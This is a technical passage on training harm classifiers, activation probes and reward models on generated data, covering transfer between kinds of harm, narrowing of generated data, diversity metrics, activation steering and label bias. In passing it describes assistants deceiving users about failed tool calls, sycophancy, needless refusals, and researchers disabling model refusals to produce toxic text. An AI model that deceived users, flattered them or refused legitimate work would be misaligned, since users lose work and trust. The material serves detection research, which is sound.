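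None of the terms requires the training set to contain every kind, or even to overlap with real use. Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on product reviews. Book reviewers complain about hackneyed characters and reviewers of kitchen products about a lid that won't stay closed, so a classifier trained on one type of review misses some of the vocabulary of the other. But people praise and criticise all sorts of products in many of the same words, and a classifier that relies on those words can work on both. Similarly, a classifier trained only on threats between colleagues might catch threats between relatives if it has learned the features that threats share rather than the features of office conversation. People who use domain randomization hope for much the same thing.

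If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both sources, so a low error on generated cases is no reason to expect a low error on real ones. This could happen if the generator's labels follow a different rule from the one the developer wants to enforce. Measuring λ requires labelled real cases, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a developer with enough of those wouldn't need to adapt a classifier from another source. A small λ is therefore usually an assumption when the harm is rare. The bound also applies to average error, and a classifier that never flags anything makes very few errors on ordinary traffic. The bound is more informative for a balanced mix of harmful and harmless cases.

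The developer can roughly estimate the divergence by training another classifier to tell generated cases from real ones. If that classifier separates them well, half the divergence approaches 1 and the bound becomes uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1. In the review experiments, the bound was far too loose to predict actual error rates, but training on product types further from the target did lead to higher errors.

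The same theory covers training on a mixture of generated and real examples. With the divergence and classifier from the review experiments, the best mix according to the bound was target data alone once there were about 3,130 labelled target examples, no matter how much other data was available. Developers rarely have thousands of real examples of a grave harm, so they will mostly be in the range where generated examples can still help.

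*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) shows how far practice can depart from the worst case. The researchers had four image generators recreate photographs of big cats and bears from captions. A neural network could tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, so a bound based on that divergence would guarantee almost nothing. They also proved that if a generator misses part of the real distribution and the set of available classifiers is flexible enough, even unlimited generated data can't rule out the worst possible classifier on that part. To show that such classifiers exist, they trained some on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled photographs. One misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the photographs.

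Ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on generated images alone, the designs with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs. For one generator, error on generated images explained 92% of the variation in error on photographs. The researchers attribute this to the tendencies of neural networks, because the data alone can't account for it.

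The classifier's excess error can still be bounded if neither the correct answer nor the classifier's score can change abruptly between similar inputs. If the classifier is right about a generated example, it is then also right about every real case within a certain distance of that example. This distance is larger when both the classifier's score and the true answer are far from the decision boundary. The excess error is at most the probability that a real case lies outside all of these neighbourhoods.

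It also matters which part of the data is missing. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the training data away from the real data. When they moved it along the boundary between the two labels, the typical error stayed well below chance even after the two sets no longer overlapped, though results varied a lot between runs. When they moved it across the boundary, one label vanished from the training set and the error soon jumped to chance level. For a harm classifier, leaving out a setting may be fairly safe if the same signs separate harmful from harmless cases there as elsewhere, but leaving out the cases that show where the boundary lies may be much riskier.

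### Measuring how far one kind covers another

Theory does not determine how much transfer there is between kinds in actual conversations. Checkervarty (2026) measured this transfer in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using probes for three different concepts.

- The high-stakes probe detects situations in which a lot is at risk. The four kinds are open-ended chatbot conversations, clinical documents, dialogues between doctors and patients, and tool calls by AI agents.
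- The harmful probe detects replies that could hurt someone who followed them. Its four kinds include bad advice about a personal dilemma and practical help with something dangerous.
- The instruction probe detects whether a reply does what the user asked. Its six kinds include needless refusals, answers that contradict a document the user supplied, and replies that answer an earlier question again.

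Each of the fourteen kinds has its own test set, with 6,462 conversations in total. In all the instruction tests and three of the four harm tests, the good and bad replies answer the same user message, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt defined the concept and gave one example, while a detailed prompt also described every kind and asked for one at a time. Checkervarty then trained linear probes on the activations of the language model Gemma-3-27B-IT, using between 10 and 590 conversations and usually eight random draws at each size.

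With detailed prompts, the high-stakes and harmful probes needed few examples. Cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.024 for the high-stakes probe, depending on the generator, and by 0.013 to 0.055 for the harmful probe. The instruction probe lost 0.076 to 0.208, and with two of the four generators it was still improving at 590 conversations.

To compare learning speeds, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the results for each test set:

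AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

Here L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is its steepness. When n equals m, the fraction is half of U − L, so m is the number of examples needed for half the total gain. The paper calls this the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction.

Across 383 curves from probes on four language models, the choice of test set, and therefore of concept, accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in the logarithm of m. The generator, the prompt and the language model being probed together accounted for less than 10%. Estimates of m for individual curves are rough, with 95% intervals spanning more than a factor of ten for about a third of the curves.

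Instruction has six kinds and the other two concepts have four each, but that alone would suggest a factor of 1.5 rather than more than seven. To find the cause, Checkervarty took each kind in turn and trained probes on examples of that kind only, on the whole mixed set, and on the mixed set without that kind. Testing all of them on the chosen kind gives two statistics, and a further experiment gives a third:

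- R is the half-gain size for the mixed set divided by the half-gain size for the kind's own examples. If examples of any kind work equally well, R is 1. If the other kinds teach the probe nothing and there are K equally common kinds, only one example in K is useful, so R is K.
- G is the gain from the mixed set without the kind, as a fraction of the gain from the whole set. It shows how much a probe can learn about a kind that is absent from its training data.
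- T is the AUROC of a probe that trains on one kind and is tested on the other kinds in the same set. It is 1 for perfect transfer and 0.5 for none.

Checkervarty repeated all of this with held-out conversations from the same sources as the test sets. The paper describes these conversations as real, but a template or a language model wrote some of the replies, so "benchmark" is a safer name. The first figure in each table cell is for generated conversations and the second is for benchmark ones.

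| Median | High-stakes (K = 4) | Harmful (K = 4) | Instruction (K = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, mixed set | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| R | 1.2 / 1.5 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 5.3 / 4.7 |
| G | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| T | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

A classifier learns an individual kind about equally quickly under every concept, with a half-gain size between 7 and 17 of that kind's own examples. The concepts differ mainly in how much examples of other kinds help. On a log10 scale, the half-gain size for instruction is 0.99 higher than for the other two concepts with the mixed generated set, but only 0.21 higher with a kind's own examples. Checkervarty attributes the remaining 79% of the gap to poor transfer between kinds. For benchmark conversations, the figure is 66%.

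G is the most useful of the three for blind spots. A high-stakes probe trained only on other kinds of dialogue handles doctor-patient dialogues almost as well as one trained on those too. But an instruction probe trained without examples of a certain kind of failure loses about a third of the possible gain on generated data and about half on benchmark data.

Results also vary widely within a concept, which the medians don't show. One kind of example under "harmful", arguably the kind a developer would least want to miss, consists of requests whose answers would enable serious harm, which the assistant either declines or carries out. Without generated examples of this kind, the median gain was only 35% of the gain from the whole set, even though the median G for "harmful" is 0.90.

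Transfer can also work in only one direction. Probes trained on benchmark examples of needless refusal performed close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure, but training on the other kinds together produced 85% of the gain on needless refusals.

This is hard to predict without training probes. Checkervarty tested 118 properties of the test conversations, most of them computed from their activations, and none predicted the half-gain size better than knowing the concept did. Each kind also has a direction in activation space that separates its positive examples from its negative ones. These directions differed about as much under high-stakes, where transfer was nearly complete, as under instruction, where it was poor. Training a probe on one kind of harm can therefore help it detect another, even when the two look unrelated by this measure.

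### Estimating the need before any real cases arrive

A developer can measure T on generated conversations alone, with no access to user traffic. Checkervarty proposes a rule for turning it into an estimate of R:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

This is the straight line between the two extremes. When T is 1, the rule gives 1. When T is 0.5, it gives K. For the three concepts, the values of T measured on generated conversations give

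high-stakes: 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.12

harmful: 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.14 = 1.84

instruction: 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0

The measured medians are about 1, 2 and 5. The rule gets the order right and comes close for the first two, but it underestimates the median for instruction by almost half. It was within a factor of two for 8 of 13 individual kinds. Its worst estimate was for long chats in which the assistant answers an earlier question again, where the rule gave 3.1 and the measured R was 32.

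The rule was more accurate on benchmark conversations, with estimates of 1.8, 2.5 and 5.1 against measured values of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.7. It was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 kinds. The form of the rule therefore seems reasonable, and the problem is that T is too high on generated data. For instruction, T was 0.80 on generated conversations and 0.59 on benchmark ones. When Checkervarty took the probes trained on one generated kind and tested them on benchmark conversations of the other kinds, T fell from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction and from 0.98 to 0.80 for high-stakes.

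Different kinds of conversation from one generator apparently have more in common than conversations of the same kind from different sources, perhaps because the generator writes in one style or makes the failures unusually clear. A developer with no real cases should therefore treat T as optimistic and generate more than the rule suggests.

The results also qualify the usual advice to favour many kinds of data over many examples of each. Kramár and colleagues concluded that the Gemini probes needed both diverse training data and a suitable design to generalise broadly. Checkervarty agrees that the prompt should include every known kind, but finds that the number of examples per kind should depend on how well training transfers between kinds. For high-stakes, a few dozen conversations spread over all four kinds come close to the best result. For instruction, each kind needs enough examples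 of its own.

### What more examples could not fix

Even when the training set included the kind of conversation being tested, probes trained on generated examples levelled off at a lower performance than probes trained on benchmark examples. With benchmarkConversations, AUROC approached 0.99 to 1.00. With generated conversations, it levelled off at medians from 0.84 (for instruction) to 0.96. Adding more examples from the same prompt did not close this gap.

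Better prompts sometimes raised the level that a probe reached. For six of the test sets, Checkervarty had a language model, Claude Opus 5, read the benchmark conversations and write five different prompts for generating similar ones. The choice of prompt changed the probe's level by up to 0.23, but the half-gain size hardly changed as long as the prompts stayed with the kind being tested. So a training set can have enough examples of a kind and still represent it badly, and counting the examples won't reveal this. Better prompts are also hardest to write for harms that developers have few examples of, because the model wrote these prompts after reading the test conversations.

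Describing the expected conversations in the prompt also helped, mostly where the general prompt had done badly. With 590 examples, switching from the general prompt to the detailed one raised AUROC for instruction by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators and by 0.03 with the fourth. The gain was 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes and at most 0.03 for harmful, where AUROC fell slightly with one generator. With the general prompt, more data sometimes lowered AUROC. For instruction probes trained on conversations by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

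Checkervarty also tried automated red teaming, in which one language model writes conversations intended to fool the probe, another judges them, and the probe trains again on those that succeeded. After ten rounds with a description of the expected conversations, AUROC rose by 0.12 for instruction, by 0.05 for high-stakes and by less than 0.01 for harmful. For each concept, the final probes did no better than the best probes trained on ordinary prompted examples. This may be partly because the attacking models were the same four that had written the original data.

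Using several generators didn't reliably fill the gaps either. Checkervarty pooled small sets of conversations that the four models had written from the general prompt. For high-stakes, average AUROC rose steadily from 0.84 with one generator to 0.94 with all four. For harmful, pooling made little difference. For instruction, the full pool did worse than conversations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct alone on four of the six kinds. Models that write in different styles can still leave out the same kinds of failure when the prompt doesn't mention them.

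It is unclear how widely these numbers apply. The ranking of concepts rests on three examples, and most of the experiments used one type of linear probe on one layer of one model. The ranking also held for probes on three smaller models where the task was learnable, but the number of examples the harmful probe needed varied considerably among those models. All the main results are AUROC scores on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so they don't show how much recall the probes would lose at a strict threshold.

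The experiments also had two advantages that developers often lack. Benchmark conversations determined when to stop training each probe on generated data, though the probe didn't learn from them directly. The list of kinds in the detailed prompt came from the test sets, so it was guaranteed to be complete. A developer who writes such a list for a new harm can measure how well each kind on it covers the others. But if nobody lists a kind and the generator never writes it, that kind has no value of T and doesn't change the Good–Turing estimate.

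## Why language models write narrow sets of examples

A generator's training largely determines how often it writes each kind of example, and the sampling settings and the prompt then narrow the range further. Each cause needs a different remedy, and some popular remedies make the text more varied without adding new kinds of examples.

### Sampling favours likely text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. Developers rarely draw in exact proportion to these probabilities, because a very unlikely token can spoil the rest of the text. Instead they adjust two settings. The temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for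 their probabilities to add up to at least p.

Suppose a generator is writing a harmful conversation and the next word decides the setting, with a 90% probability of an office, 9% of a family home and 1% of a prison. At a temperature of 0.7, these probabilities become 96.3%, 3.6% and 0.16%, which makes the prison about six times rarer. With top-p at 0.9, the model samples only from the most likely words that together reach 90%, so it always chooses the office. These are ordinary values, and Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, used both to generate training data with twelve models. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that even a model that matched its training data perfectly would over-represent the most common text if the decoding method favours likely sequences.

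Raising the temperature has a limited effect on variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models told to choose evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some choices, training had left the odds in favour of one option at over a million to one, which no temperature that the providers allow would even out.

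### Training for good replies narrows the range

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements about which of two replies is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these judgements contain a bias towards typical text, because people like what is familiar and easy to read. They model the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

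r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the reply's real merit, π_ref is the probability that the base model gives it, ε is noise, and α measures the bias. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct, and checked whether the raters found the more typical reply more helpful. They did: α came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

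Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several replies have equal merit, the exponential is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their shares. When α equals β, γ is 2, and the shares of the office, the family home and the prison go from 90%, 9% and 1% to about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. The prison story is as good as the others, but it now appears only about once in 8,000 examples. A request for "an example of a harmful conversation" has many equally good answers, so it is susceptible to this effect.

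Preference training isn't the only cause, and may not be the main one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers published a copy after every stage of training. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from the output of two other models, and another 4% during preference training. The version trained to answer directly learned from more varied sources, and lost 38% during supervised fine-tuning and another 23% during preference training. A version that skipped both stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

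Some of this loss of diversity is welcome because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. For stories, a judge model preferred the fully trained versions to the base model more than 97% of the time, although they had lost over 60% of its diversity. A developer who reads generated examples one by one will see competent writing and may not notice that the same few plots recur.

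Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that output can be more diverse than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset. Measuring the diversity of a particular generator's output is therefore safer than assuming it is narrow.

### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that combining models may add little diversity if the models' training overlaps. They took 100 real open-ended requests and sampled 50 replies to each from each of 25 models. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above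 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models of the same family even produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the baseline was too easy to exceed. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, so any two replies that stay on topic look alike by comparison. They instead used pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one reply calling time a river and another calling it a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs did so, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. The models do repeat themselves, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is two to three times that of this stricter baseline. Nobody has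 measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be.

Their count of actual ideas is more useful to someone building a training set. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 recent models, 80.5% involved a river. The replies contained 37 different comparisons, and 23 of them appeared in fewer than seven replies each. Of the 37, 26 came only from replies that listed several metaphors instead of giving just one. So the models can write unusual cases, but a developer who requests one example at a time will mostly get the most common one.

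### Refusals and softened examples

Safety training discourages language models from writing the harmful examples that a harm classifier needs. The clearest numbers come from *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which sent the same 155,380 prompts to eight models. Half of the prompts called for hostile views about a group of people and half for favourable ones. Four of the eight models and two moderation tools then judged each reply, and a reply counted as hate speech if at least four of the six judges labelled it that way.

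| Generator | Prompts with a usable reply | Usable replies judged hateful | Hateful examples (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 800 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 3,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 28,800 |

Claude 3 Haiku mostly refused to write hate speech. GPT-4o-mini usually complied, but its output was seldom hateful, which a developer who counted only refusals would miss. A second filter caught a further 8.6% of outputs that were not open refusals but added disclaimers or discussed hate speech in the abstract. *ToxiGAN* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reluctant or failed to write explicitly toxic text, even with prompts designed to elicit it.

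Using a generator that doesn't refuse solves only part of the problem. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, disabled the refusals of several open models and had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The human-written data contained 390 distinct insults, and the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. The generated sets differed more from the human data in how often they used particular words. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

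The researchers then trained models to rewrite toxic text politely. Models trained on toxic text generated from the same neutral sentences scored 0.43 to 0.46 on a combined measure of quality, compared with 0.48 for models trained on human data. When the generators started from negative film reviews instead, scores fell as low as 0.32. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor vocabulary, but one of the low-scoring sets contained 386 distinct insults, nearly as many as the human data. The models trained on the low-scoring sets lost points mainly because they changed the meaning of the sentences. The experiment shows that generators are repetitive even when they don't refuse to write toxic text, but it provides less evidence about how much the repetition harms a classifier.

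### The list in the prompt

A language model mostly writes about what the prompt names, even when it doesn't refuse and its output is varied. Every *PersonaHate* prompt names one of 34 groups, which the researchers took from earlier work and which are defined by race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality or disability. The list doesn't include old people or people who are abused over masks or vaccines.

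The generators could write about six newer topics, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues had to name the topics in new prompts to get examples. They generated and labelled 540 examples, half of them hateful. Training on these raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 61.0% to 76.7% on real posts about the new topics. The model had no earlier training as a hate detector in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from learning the task itself rather than the new topics.

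Working from a list of target groups can also cover them more evenly than collecting whatever posts turn up. In HateXplain, a dataset of real posts, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples and the ten least common for 2.7%. *PersonaHate*'s training set has nearly equal numbers of examples for all 34 groups.

### Measuring variety

Developers usually check diversity with automatic scores, most of which count words.

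- **n-gram diversity** is the number of distinct runs of n words divided by the total number of such runs. A score of 1 means that no run appears twice.
- **The compression ratio** is the size of the whole set of texts divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity.
- **Embedding spread** is the average distance between the embeddings of two examples, usually 1 minus their cosine similarity.
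- **The Vendi score** turns the same similarities into an effective number of different examples. It is 1 if all K examples are identical and K if they have nothing in common.

The first two depend on length, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar size. A more serious flaw is that they compare wording rather than meaning. "The agent hid the failed search from its user" and "An assistant concealed that its lookup had returned nothing" share no run of four words, so their 4-gram diversity is a perfect 1, yet both describe deception about a failed tool call. "The assistant told the user that the refund had gone through" and "The assistant told the user that the pills were safe" share four such runs, which lowers the score to 11/15, or 0.73, although the first lie is about money and the second could kill someone.

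Actual models show the same divergence. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a word-based diversity score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning model, while embedding spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning model's vocabulary was far more varied, but its stories were more alike in substance. The Vendi score, which estimates how many of the 16 stories were effectively distinct, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

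Embeddings measure variety better than word counts do, but they still don't show how many kinds of example a set contains. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompt in five ways, for instance by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. Every rewording increased the spread of the embeddings, and in one case the pooled replies used nearly three times as many dimensions. The most common idea also became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. To measure coverage, a developer has to sort a sample of examples by situation and form of harm and count the groups.

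### Steering the generator from the inside

A developer can also produce harmful examples by changing the generator's activations while it writes, a technique known as activation steering. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether the resulting text makes good training data. In the simplest version, they ran the model on 128 pairs of texts, one that showed a concept and one that didn't, and took the average difference between the activations as a steering vector v. During generation they replaced the activations h with

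h + λ · v

where a larger λ pushes harder towards the concept. They tried four ways of computing v on two sizes of the model OLMo 2, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The four concepts were toxicity, hallucination (invented claims), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a supplied document.

The researchers used a language model to score how clearly each text showed the concept (success), a reward model to score its coherence, and word-based measures to assess diversity. Raising λ generally increased success and reduced coherence. It also made the set of texts more repetitive, by the compression measure, in seven of the eight combinations of concept and model. The smaller generator usually balanced these qualities better, so the researchers used only its text to train classifiers.

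For each run, they replaced all the harmful examples in a real training set with generated ones, kept the original harmless examples, and fine-tuned a language model as a classifier. This table gives AUROC on the original test sets.

| Concept | Original harmful examples | Prompted | Best steered | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
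| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

For three of the four concepts, the best steered run beat prompting. For unfaithfulness, the researchers did another 24 runs that steered a single layer instead of all of them, and 12 of these beat prompting. In total, 41 of 136 steering configurations beat prompting. Comparing only the best runs also favors steering, because nobody knows in advance which run will do best on the test set. For hallucination, the steered run with the highest validation score reached 0.988 on the test set, slightly below prompting.

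The failures came largely from steering too strongly. With the simplest method, raising the steering strength λ from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the hallucination classifier's AUROC from 0.988 to 0.653. Across the runs, success at expressing the concept, considered on its own, correlated with worse classifiers. Strongly steered text shows the concept clearly but becomes garbled and repetitive, and a classifier trained on it learns to recognise an exaggerated version of the concept.

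Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, each scaled from 0 to 1:

3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

This average is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever any one of the three scores is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. Including n-gram diversity raised the correlation with AUROC from 0.38 to 0.43 for sycophancy and from −0.05 to 0.27 for unfaithfulness. In the single-layer runs, the correlation was 0.64. These results modestly support the idea that diversity matters, but each correlation comes from only 24 to 28 runs, and n-gram diversity measures only variety in wording. The table shows much larger differences between generated and original examples. For sycophancy, the best steered data recovered only about a fifth of what prompting had lost.

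### Asking for variety explicitly

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several replies with a probability for each, because they expect the typical answer to such a request to be a varied set. In creative writing, this increased semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one reply at a time, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the possible answers, or worse. This is consistent with the example of metaphors for time, where the rare ideas appeared in lists.

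A developer can also specify details in the prompt instead of leaving them to the generator. In 2023, Yu and colleagues proposed attribute prompts, which vary features such as subtopic, style and length from one example to the next. This is similar to domain randomization, but it varies a list of attributes instead of a simulator's parameters.

Personas extend the idea to the imagined speaker. For *PersonaHate*, researchers used a language model to describe the sort of person who might have written each of a set of hateful posts from the forum 4chan. Removing near-duplicates left 257,473 descriptions, to which the researchers added 200,000 general ones from an existing collection. They then picked 2,285 by repeatedly choosing the persona farthest from all those already selected, so that common types of speaker didn't crowd out rare ones. Each prompt combined a persona with a target group.

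With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, personas raised the average embedding distance between outputs from 0.42 to 0.58. More importantly, the outputs came closer to a separate reference collection, with the largest distance from any reference text to its nearest generated one falling from 0.81 to 0.67. Personas that differed more tended to produce texts that differed more (rank correlation 0.61). The 4chan personas led to hateful text three times as often as the general ones, which led to more varied text.

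The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, from scratch as a hate detector on the final training set of 67,452 examples. It reached an average F1 of 77.5% on four outside benchmarks, three of them written by people. Several much larger models without such training scored between 73% and 81%.

### Using several generators

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also separated the effect of using more generators from the effect of using more groups. They trained DeBERTa-v3 on 10,000 examples each time and averaged the results over five runs.

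| Generators | Target groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.4% |
| 1 | 34 | 74.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 76.4% |

Adding seven generators helped more than adding 29 groups, and brought the score within about a point of the score from the full training set, which is nearly seven times larger. Checkervarty's pooled generators gave no reliable improvement, but their conversations came from a general prompt that didn't list the kinds of harm, whereas every *PersonaHate* prompt specified a speaker and a target. Using several generators may therefore help mainly by varying how a known kind of harm is expressed.

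To compare a mixture of generators with human writing, Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on answers to the same questions from people, from one model, or from four models of similar size. They computed the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' output, which is low when another model can easily predict the text. For the smaller Llama, the original model's output scored 1.30. Training on its own answers lowered this to 1.26, training on four models' answers raised it to 1.38, and training on human answers raised it to 2.68. Using four models' answers reversed the narrowing, but closed less than a tenth of the gap between single-model and human data. The experiment tested models that generate text, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

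### Model collapse

The best-known warning about generated data comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that when models train on their own output over several generations, rare content disappears first and eventually the text no longer resembles the original. They called this model collapse. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) summarises the two causes they identified: a finite sample leaves out unlikely cases, and a model never fits its training data exactly.

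The first mechanism alone can make a kind of example vanish. Suppose one conversation in a set of 100 involves a prison. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new conversations, which become the only training data for the next model, and the process repeats. The chance that the first new set contains no prison conversation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. After two generations it is 53%, and after ten it is above 80%. The share can also drift upwards, so on average it stays at 1%. But a kind of example whose share reaches zero can't come back, because no later model sees one.

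This depends on discarding the old data. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a 2024 reply in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. In the example, the original prison conversation would remain in every training set. Its share of the total would shrink, but the new conversations would on average keep conversations of its kind at about 1%. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) likewise describes collapse as inevitable when synthetic data replace the old data, and models as stable in the long run when the data accumulate.

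A classifier is normally trained on one round of generated examples, and it writes nothing that could feed a next round. Whatever the generator rarely or never writes is missing from those examples, but the loss doesn't compound. The generator may also have inherited gaps from earlier models, as Olmo 3 did after learning from two others.

A developer can unintentionally create a feedback loop by using generated examples as seeds for the next batch of prompts, or by keeping only the new examples that the current classifier already recognises as harmful. The second practice carries the classifier's blind spots from each version to the next.

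Keeping real examples in the mix helps even when there is no loop. Deshpande and colleagues found that when they added steered examples to the original harmful ones instead of replacing the originals, the classifier stayed about as good as before, even if the steered examples were poor. But if a developer has no real examples of some harm, the classifier will learn about that harm only from the generator's version of it.

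## Reward models and other classifiers trained on labels from a model

Varied and realistic examples still need correct labels. Developers increasingly get the labels from a language model too, so any mistake the model makes consistently ends up in the labels.

### The loss, and where synthetic data enters

Developers usually train a reward model r on pairs of replies to the same prompt x. In each pair, a person or a model has marked one reply, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

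P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If both replies get the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the marked winner leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, most strongly for pairs the reward model currently gets wrong. The loss doesn't depend on who picked the winner or why.

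Training data for a reward model can be synthetic in three ways. A language model can write the replies, judge which reply is better, or deliberately improve or damage an existing reply, so that the edit determines the label. *West-of-N* (2024) combines the first two. It samples many replies to a prompt and uses an existing reward model to choose the best and the worst as a new training pair. These pairs improved reward models about as much as collecting more human judgements did.

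A harm classifier typically minimises a similar loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labeller's label, which counts as correct. With enough data, the classifier's score approaches the probability that the labeller would call a text harmful.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the better reply is the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 20. Two labellers each get 80 pairs right. One makes mistakes at random, and the other always picks the longer reply.

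| Correct labels | Better reply is longer (80 pairs) | Better reply is shorter (20 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 64 | 16 |
| Always picks the longer reply | 80 | 0 |

The first labeller prefers the better reply four times out of five in both groups. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the better reply leads by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. Perfect labels would produce a wider lead, but the order is right. The chance that most labels for a certain sort of pair are wrong falls from about 6% with five labels to 0.04% with 25. But if a share e of the labels is flipped at random, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn the same thing, which is 2.8 times as many when e is 20%.

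With the second labeller, every label in the smaller group is wrong. The reward model learns that longer is better, and another million labels only make it more confident. Both labellers are 80% accurate, so a developer can't distinguish them by measuring accuracy on a random sample. To see the difference, the developer has to sort the mistakes by what the pairs have in common.

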